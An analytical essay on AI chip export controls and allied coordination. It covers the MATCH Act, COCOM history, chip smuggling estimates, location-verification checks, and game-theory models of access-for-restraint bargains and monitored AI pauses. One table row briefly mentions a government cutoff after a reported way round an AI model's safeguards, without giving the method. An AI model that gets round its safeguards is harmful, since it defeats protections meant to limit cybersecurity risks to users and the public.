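Suppose a supplier country would earn 10 from selling a tool to China. The sale also harms security, and the country bears 3 of that harm. If it sells, the United States imposes a penalty of 9 with probability r. Selling is worth 10 − 3 − 9r and holding back is worth 0, so the country holds back only if r is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

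If the United States itself sells China something similar, China gets the capability anyway, so the supplier country suffers the harm of 3 whether or not it sells. Holding back is then worth −3, and the country prefers it only if 9r is at least 10. Since r is a probability and can't exceed 1, even certain punishment would not be enough to make the country hold back.

Another foreign supplier can have the same effect. If it fills the gap with probability b, holding back prevents only 3(1 − b) of the harm, and r must be at least (7 + 3b)/9. If b is above two-thirds, no value of r is enough. With r at 0.9, two such suppliers would both hold back if each trusted the other to do the same, but both would sell if each expected the other to sell. So a coalition can collapse because its members start to doubt one another, even if their interests haven't changed.

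| Case | Lowest r at which the country holds back |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.78 |
| The country bears 8 of the harm | 0.22 |
| China would punish it for holding back, at a cost of 1 | 0.89 |
| China would punish it at a cost of 3 | None |
| The United States sells a similar item | None |
| The same, but competition cuts the country's earnings to 6 | 0.67 |

In the last row, a competitor's sales reduce what the country can earn, which the basic example leaves out. But r would probably fall too, because it is hard to punish an ally for selling what your own companies sell. The Dutch government can make this argument now that Washington has approved Nvidia's H200 sales, although chips and chipmaking tools aren't the same thing.

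The example also treats a country as one decision-maker, although ASML's shareholders get the revenue and the whole population bears the harm. It covers only one sale, whereas allies deal with each other for decades. It leaves out the possibility that Washington could pay the supplier not to sell. If the sale would do the United States more than 7 of harm, Washington could compensate the supplier and still be better off.

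### The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers without waiting for its allies, and in January 2023 it reached an unpublished agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan then required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July 2023. The Netherlands required them from September for ASML's better immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are one step below its extreme ultraviolet ones.

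Chinese factories used the delay to stock up, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. Washington also lost patience, and in October 2023 it used its own rules to stop ASML from sending some older immersion machines to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models from Washington in September 2024 and extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

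In answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called this approach "surgical". Dutch rules name no target country, officials judge each application on its merits, and a licence requirement is not a ban. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia, that agrees common control lists by consensus. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted goods outside these lists on their own in 2023, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* goes too far in arguing that they can't, but it is right that new controls take them a lot of legal work.

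South Korea has more to lose inside China, where Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories that need foreign equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced the companies' open-ended permission to bring in American equipment with yearly approvals, which it can threaten to withhold each year. Seoul has been reluctant to restrain the companies itself. When Beijing restricted purchases from Micron in 2023, Washington reportedly wanted the Korean companies not to take Micron's customers, but a Korean official said that was for the companies to decide.

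An American rule also led to Taiwan's biggest step, when TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020. The Taiwanese government added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025.

### American rules for foreign machines

The United States claims authority over foreign-made goods mainly through two rules. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology, and the other covers goods with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent. In December 2024 the United States extended the first rule to many foreign chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

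Some members of Congress think allies have had enough time to match American export controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers can't service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The MATCH Act's sponsors complain that American restrictions are tighter than those of close allies (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that Micron, which competes with Chinese memory makers, is a driving force behind the bill.

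The version that went before a House committee in April 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work as follows:

1. Officials list the tools that China can't yet make well in large numbers, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. They have 240 days from the bill's passage to persuade other supplier countries to match American controls, with one possible extension of 60 days.
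3. If a country doesn't, the Commerce Department applies American controls to its tools, including any with more than zero percent controlled American content.
4. The department may lift those controls once the country adopts its own, and must restore them if the country weakens its own.
5. The law expires after five years.

This would raise r and, because it covers every allied supplier, lower b. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that writing the threat into law makes it credible. But Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to keep discretion over how hard it enforces the law, and ChinaTalk expects it to enforce only the minimum. If allies expect the same, r could stay below 0.78 even after Congress passes the law.

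China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. The bill would ban all sales of immersion DUV machines there, van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The effect on China is less certain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign service. But many of the engineers who service them are Chinese and could keep doing so for a new employer. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, especially for lithography, where Chinese companies meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, according to CSIS.

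Allied resistance has grown as the bill has advanced. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026).

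Congressional leaders plan to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with a bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026).

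### How the Cold War coalition held

From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced them under its own law. Any member could veto another's request for an exception.

The veto helped hold the coalition together, because a company that gave up a Soviet order knew that a French or Japanese competitor wasn't supposed to get it either. The members also feared the Soviet army, so each bore a large share of the harm, as in the second row of the table. They were less united over China. COCOM restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other members followed.

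In COCOM's best-known leak, between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese toolmaker Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. The export applications described simpler equipment. An employee of a Japanese trading company told COCOM in 1985, but Toshiba Machine denied it and Japanese officials accepted the denial.

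The scandal became public in 1987. Japan prosecuted two executives, raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and hired more export officials. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm, and Congress barred it and Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years. It is unclear how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The American Action Forum concludes that COCOM as a whole delayed the other side in acquiring technology but didn't stop it.

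Japan and Norway tightened enforcement quickly, which gives some support to the case for pressure. But Toshiba Machine had broken a rule that Japan already accepted, while ASML breaks no Dutch rule when it services a machine in Shanghai. ChinaTalk discusses a closer precedent from 1982, when President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk suggests that allies would react less strongly now, because Washington has been negotiating with them for years and tool sales matter less to Europe's security than the pipeline did.

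### Smugglers and transit countries

Companies and brokers can break ranks even when their governments don't. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and close to what the American developer xAI had at the time. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

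Epoch reached its figure in two ways. First it added up public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for errors and assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Then it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales. The two methods give similar answers, 530,000 and 700,000, but they rely on some of the same news reports, and the second uses assumptions from CNAS. The true figure could easily be half or double Epoch's.

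Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Some of the gap may come from goods shipped through a third port, because the two customs services can record those goods differently.

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring the risk of prison, a smuggler selling at those prices can lose a third to a half of all shipments and still break even. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported cases were more than double the annual US budget for enforcing export controls. The chipmaker and server maker also get their normal price, whether or not they know where the goods are going.

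Beijing has little reason to stop the trade, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Transit countries earn money from trade and data centres but bear little of the security harm, so whether they enforce the controls depends largely on how they expect Washington to react. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it has charged three men with fraud under its own laws over $390 million of servers. Malaysia, whose data centres depend on American chips, has required permits to export or tranship those chips since July 2025.

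American enforcement has been uneven too. Reiners says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to enforce the chip rules loosely. That changed after reports in November 2026 that chips linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reached a Chinese data centre. The scandal also revived the MATCH Act, which had looked unlikely to pass. On 8 December American prosecutors unsealed an indictment, not yet tested in court, accusing a Chinese executive of diverting Nvidia servers on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion.

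### What location checks would change

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore gets to the chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without getting another device to answer for it. To prevent that, the chip also needs a secret key that is hard to copy.

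The Chip Security Act, which may also be added to the defence bill, would require exporters to use a safeguard of this kind. Nvidia's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). In late November Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

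The bill allows inspections instead of signals, but Rehman points out that they need only be "periodic", not random, so an owner could borrow chips for the day of the inspection or hide the evidence.

Location checks would mainly help investigators. If a chip stopped responding, or responded too slowly, they would know which buyer to visit without waiting for a journalist or whistleblower. If detection rose well above Epoch's guess of a quarter, and investigators acted fast enough to stop later shipments, much of the trade would become unprofitable. The checks would do nothing about chips already in China that lack the feature, or about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. They would also give foreign customers another reason to worry about American control of their hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features.

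### Pressure or consent?

Persuasion has been slow. The first Dutch restrictions on immersion machines took effect 11 months after the American rules, and the gap in servicing remains after four years. CSIS adds that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut its staff's contact with foreign governments, so a new attempt could be even slower.

A supplier under threat can comply quickly but then remove the American parts that give Washington power over it, as a European satellite maker did. This would be hard for ASML, which gets many of its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. A Japanese company, Gigaphoton, also makes light sources for DUV machines, but switching suppliers would not be enough under the House text. That text covers foreign equipment containing a chip presumed to come from American technology, which could include almost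 any modern machine. Removing half the American parts might be enough under a 25 percent limit on American content, but it would not exempt ASML from the House rule. The broader rule therefore gives Europe more reason to want complete independence.

Allies compelled to join controls could also enforce them half-heartedly. American officials depend on Dutch and Japanese customs officers to notice false paperwork, and Japan's first response to the Toshiba tip shows how little a government may find when it isn't looking hard. Reiners warns that coercing Europe would strengthen its anti-American politicians. He also says European governments don't share the US interest in weakening Chinese AI, which means they see less harm to themselves if it advances.

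The Dutch experience suggests that pressure works best when it leaves the ally in charge of licensing. The United States restricted ASML's older machines in 2023, and within a year the Dutch government had put them under its own licences. Under the MATCH Act, American controls could similarly end once an ally adopts matching ones. But the act sets the terms in advance, including a presumption of denial for the listed factories, which conflicts with the Dutch practice of judging each case.

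Accepting those terms could also expose an ally to Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting chip shortage shut Honda factories in Mexico. In the example, an ally that expects retaliation worth more than 2 will keep selling even if an American penalty is certain. Washington would then have to raise the penalty, pay the ally, or help it withstand the retaliation.

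## Could access in exchange for restraint slow a race better than denial?

A government could offer chips or models to a country that accepts limits on what it builds, instead of withholding them. The offer works only if that country believes the supply will continue as long as it keeps to the limits. This is the assurance problem, which a stronger threat doesn't solve.

Suppose a country gains 10 a year from access to American chips and would lose 6 by keeping to the limits attached to it. It expects to have access with probability a if it keeps to the limits and b if it breaks them. Complying is worth 10a − 6 and refusing is worth 10b, so it complies only if a − b is greater than 0.6. With a at 0.95 and b at 0.2, it complies. If it comes to doubt the supplier's promises and a falls to 0.7, it refuses, although breaking the limits is as likely to end its access as before. If a falls to 0.55,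 it refuses even when breaking the limits is certain to end its access.

Washington hasn't tried trading access for restraint with China. It has relaxed export controls in return for a share of chip sales and a pause in China's rare-earth controls, but not in return for limits on what Chinese developers build. The evidence therefore comes from formal models, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a deal with the UAE.

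### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain between two states, one of which is ahead. In each period, either state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Each discovery has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race and leaves the loser permanently worse off.

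Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends for good and both states race. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

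Neither side needs a court to enforce this, but it holds only if the gap is the right size. In one of their examples:

| Discoveries behind | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races, because it could well overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Stops sharing, because it has little to fear | Race |

The leader shares only while the laggard threatens to overtake it. If losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard in this example would accept the deal however far behind it was, but the leader would never share, because it has less to fear from a race. When ordinary advances are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without a deal. When they are worth a great deal, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

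An export control that widens the lead could therefore remove the leader's reason to bargain. This fits a suspicion Geopolitechs found among some Chinese observers, that Washington wants talks only when its lead is small. But the model measures gaps in discoveries rather than time, so it doesn't show whether a lag of a few months is inside the range.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails where sharing knowledge with it works. A laggard that stops research in return for payment falls further behind with every discovery, and once it is too far back to threaten a race, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that too, so it would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the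 leader can't take the knowledge back and the laggard stays close enough to race.

A developer can offer access to a hosted AI model as a reward for restraint and switch it off later. The customer gets answers but little of the knowledge behind them, apart from what it can extract by distillation. Stopping chip deliveries has a less immediate effect, because chips already delivered keep working, but they soon become outdated.

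The laggard also has to agree to lose the race, so the bargain works only when transformative AI is likely to be far off. In the example, the leader has a 4 percent chance of reaching it in each period, so the laggard can expect about 25 periods of shared technology first. A government that expects transformative AI within two years would have little time to benefit and more reason to race.

Stafford and Trager find cases in which a bargain of access for restraint holds even though the leader can't see any of the laggard's research. The laggard doesn't cheat in these cases because secret research is expensive and an accident would expose it. In other cases the laggard would gain from secret research, so the leader refuses to share.

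Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The American and Soviet draft only barred other states from getting the bomb, and several countries capable of building one objected. The superpowers then added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. This sharing may have worked against the treaty's aim. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The risk of civilian help being diverted to weapons looks greater with AI, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas chips that run a hospital's software can later be used to train a cyberweapon.

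### A treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI chips. An international agency would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful models and check that governments enforce them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", supplier countries would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that pass this check. A state that failed could regain access by meeting the standards later.

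The suppliers would begin by giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording its owner in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies. Random audits and security features built into the chips would follow. The suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the agency only after that. Belfield expects the threat of withholding to work because chips age too quickly for a state to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The threat would also require agreement from only the few governments that dominate the supply chain.

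Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start without China, because of the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. The agreement might then persuade Gulf states to regulate their AI developers, but it wouldn't restrain the main rival. Belfield responds that the existing controls simply cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because since January 2026 China has had a way to buy H200s that doesn't depend on how it regulates AI.

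Belfield also thought that chip smuggling was small in scale. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests it was not, so the register would have to work well for a threat to withhold chips to have much effect.

### The promise to the UAE

The nearest working example is the US-UAE partnership of May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a one-gigawatt AI data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, that must meet American security standards. After the joint working group that monitors progress met in March 2026, the United States reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that officials called the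 promise "ironclad".

The chips arrived slowly. The UAE's ambassador welcomed the American authorisation in November 2025 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*), but confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips only in May 2026, a year after the deal (UAE Embassy, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*). In July the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies import AI chips without licences. These companies include G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi site. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that G42 must become American within nine months, and that critics still fear it could rent its computing power to Beijing.

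The partnership shows that a government will accept intrusive conditions for a dependable supply of chips. It offers much less evidence that such deals slow a race. The UAE agreed to protect the chips and limit its cooperation with China, but it did not agree to restrain its own AI development, and the new data centres will add to the world's computing power.

Washington also loosened the rules for reasons well beyond security compliance. The new rule cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It also promised favourable treatment for chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed investor. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency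 from a company linked to President Trump's family, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the security risks. Other governments could reasonably conclude that access depends on pleasing the current president as well as on guarding the chips. That lowers *a*, the chance that a country keeps its access if it keeps its side of the bargain.

### Rules for cutting off an ally

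An American company can't promise its customers uninterrupted service, because a government order overrides its contracts. Chavez argues that only Washington can provide this assurance, by limiting its own power to cut off allies and partners that meet agreed security terms. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have broken or strained most of the proposed rules:

| | Chavez's proposal | The June 2026 order |
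|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Specific reasons, such as diversion, evading sanctions, stealing model weights or a serious security breach | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards, which officials feared created serious cybersecurity risks |
| Notice | A warning and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster track for narrowly defined emergencies | Immediate effect, with no warning to allies |
| Scope | The narrowest restriction that meets the concern | Every foreign national |
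| Continuity | Essential public services keep running, and a full cutoff is the last resort | Only American organisations regained access on 26 June |

The emergency track might still have allowed the order, so the rules would have mattered most afterwards, when Washington was deciding whom to readmit.

Chavez's main worry is that the power to cut off an ally is in permanent law, but any promise to use it sparingly is only policy, which a president can revoke overnight. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on sharing AI safety tests. Chavez would first write limits on this power into individual deals under the federal AI export programme, then put them into law once they had proved workable. Until then, the main protection is that breaking a promise would embarrass the officials who had publicly called it ironclad and make their next one less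 believable.

Even a law would be weaker than the strongest GPS pledge, which Washington backed by building satellites that couldn't blur the civilian signal. The AI equivalent would be giving the ally a copy of the model's weights, which creates a much greater risk of theft. Still, legal limits would probably reduce allies' reasons to build their own AI, since a dominant supplier can gain by binding itself. Chavez doesn't propose extending those limits to China.

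### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both race although both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers caution as long as it expects the other to be cautious. (The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together, though each may settle for a rabbit if he doubts the others.)

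Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. In their model for RAND, the country that first builds AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country hurries, the cautious one wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, war or an uncontrolled system. A country that hurries alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and a stag hunt if it is less.

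B represents what the loser gets from using the winner's AI, so a lasting policy of denial would lower it, though Abraham and colleagues don't apply the model to export controls. The table shows how confident each country must be in the other's caution before caution is its better choice, with A = 100 and x = 0.3. The required confidence under their payoffs is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

| Shared cost of haste (c) | Confidence needed if B = 20 | Confidence needed if B = 0 |
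|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hurrying always pays | Hurrying always pays |
| 18 | 89% | Hurrying always pays |
| 25 | 64% | 80% |
| 40 | 40% | 50% |

When c is 18, denial turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25 or 40, denial means each side needs more trust to cooperate, and it probably reduces the trust they have. When c is 10, both countries race with or without denial, so there is no cooperation for it to disrupt.

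Denial could also weaken the incentive to hurry, because a country short of chips may gain little by it. If haste raised its chance of winning by 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would gain only 10 from hurrying even with B at 0, compared with 16 without denial. The model can't show which effect is larger for the United States and China, because it treats the two countries as identical.

Access before AGI arrives could also reward caution. Suppose c is 18 and B is 0, so that a country gains 2 by hurrying alone. Suppose also that each country keeps to its chosen pace until someone builds AGI, and that a country loses access if it hurries. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, access worth slightly more than 0.2 a round is enough to make caution the better choice. If the chance is 50 percent, access must be worth more than 2 a round. Access is therefore a weak inducement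 to a country that thinks the race is nearly over, as it is in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, and both would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous misjudgements. They also defend chip sales, which they say benefit American households and keep other countries dependent on American technology.

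Babic and Wong argue that the race is a stag hunt, but they don show that the advantage of coming first is small compared with the shared danger of haste. They need to show this because two rivals can't both have a military advantage over each other, even though many people can share a model. Governments would also have to believe it, and an administration that seeks "unchallenged" technological dominance presumably thinks the advantage is large. People who disagree about chip sales may therefore agree about how export controls work and differ only on how much winning matters.

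### How long could a pause last?

Even if both countries agreed to stop making their models more capable, each would still have to detect a secret programme in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan shows that this gets harder the longer the pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

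In the main example, the follower starts six months behind. Monitoring is measured by the average number of times a month it would expose a secret programme.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up secretly | Monitoring needed to deter it | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

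Each country gets 2.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. A 32 percent chance of being exposed in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But monitoring costs 27 per unit and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, units. The monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds that limit after 18.9 months.

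Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest effect, raising the agreement's maximum length to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the maximum falls to 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the maximum rises to 25.5 months. All of these are shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

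The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan instead uses the disaster risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than resume such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made racing less deadly. With these risks, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

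Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Yet in the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, with no response from the leader, still reaches the final milestone after the leader. If all that matters is who reaches that milestone first, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The finding that a pause becomes harder to police as compute grows is more reliable than any of the dates. It also suggests a remedy the model leaves out, which is to limit new chips as well as new models during the pause.

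### What controls could add to a bargain

Supporters of denial can fairly say that a government can't trade access unless it is able to withhold it. Controls may also make a pause easier to police. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises that to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. But equal compute would cut it to 4.4 months, so giving a rival equal access to chips in exchange for a pause could make the pause unenforceable.

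After four years, though, the controls have led Beijing to negotiate over chips and minerals but haven't produced any limits on AI development. This doesn't show that exchanging access for restraint would fail, because Washington hasn't offered to lift the controls in return for such limits. But such an offer may now appeal less to China, which capped its purchases of H200s in 2026 to protect its own chipmakers. China would give up less for American chips as its own improve.

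A better offer would let a rival use AI widely without helping it much to train stronger models. Belfield describes how suppliers could export chips with slow connections to one another, which owners couldn't easily join into a large training cluster, to countries that aren't allowed the ordinary versions. In RAND's terms, this would make second place more valuable without making haste much more effective. Chips already delivered would also keep working after a change of president, so the buyer would depend less on an American promise. But AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, so a large stock of chips that can only run models would still help a rival catch up.
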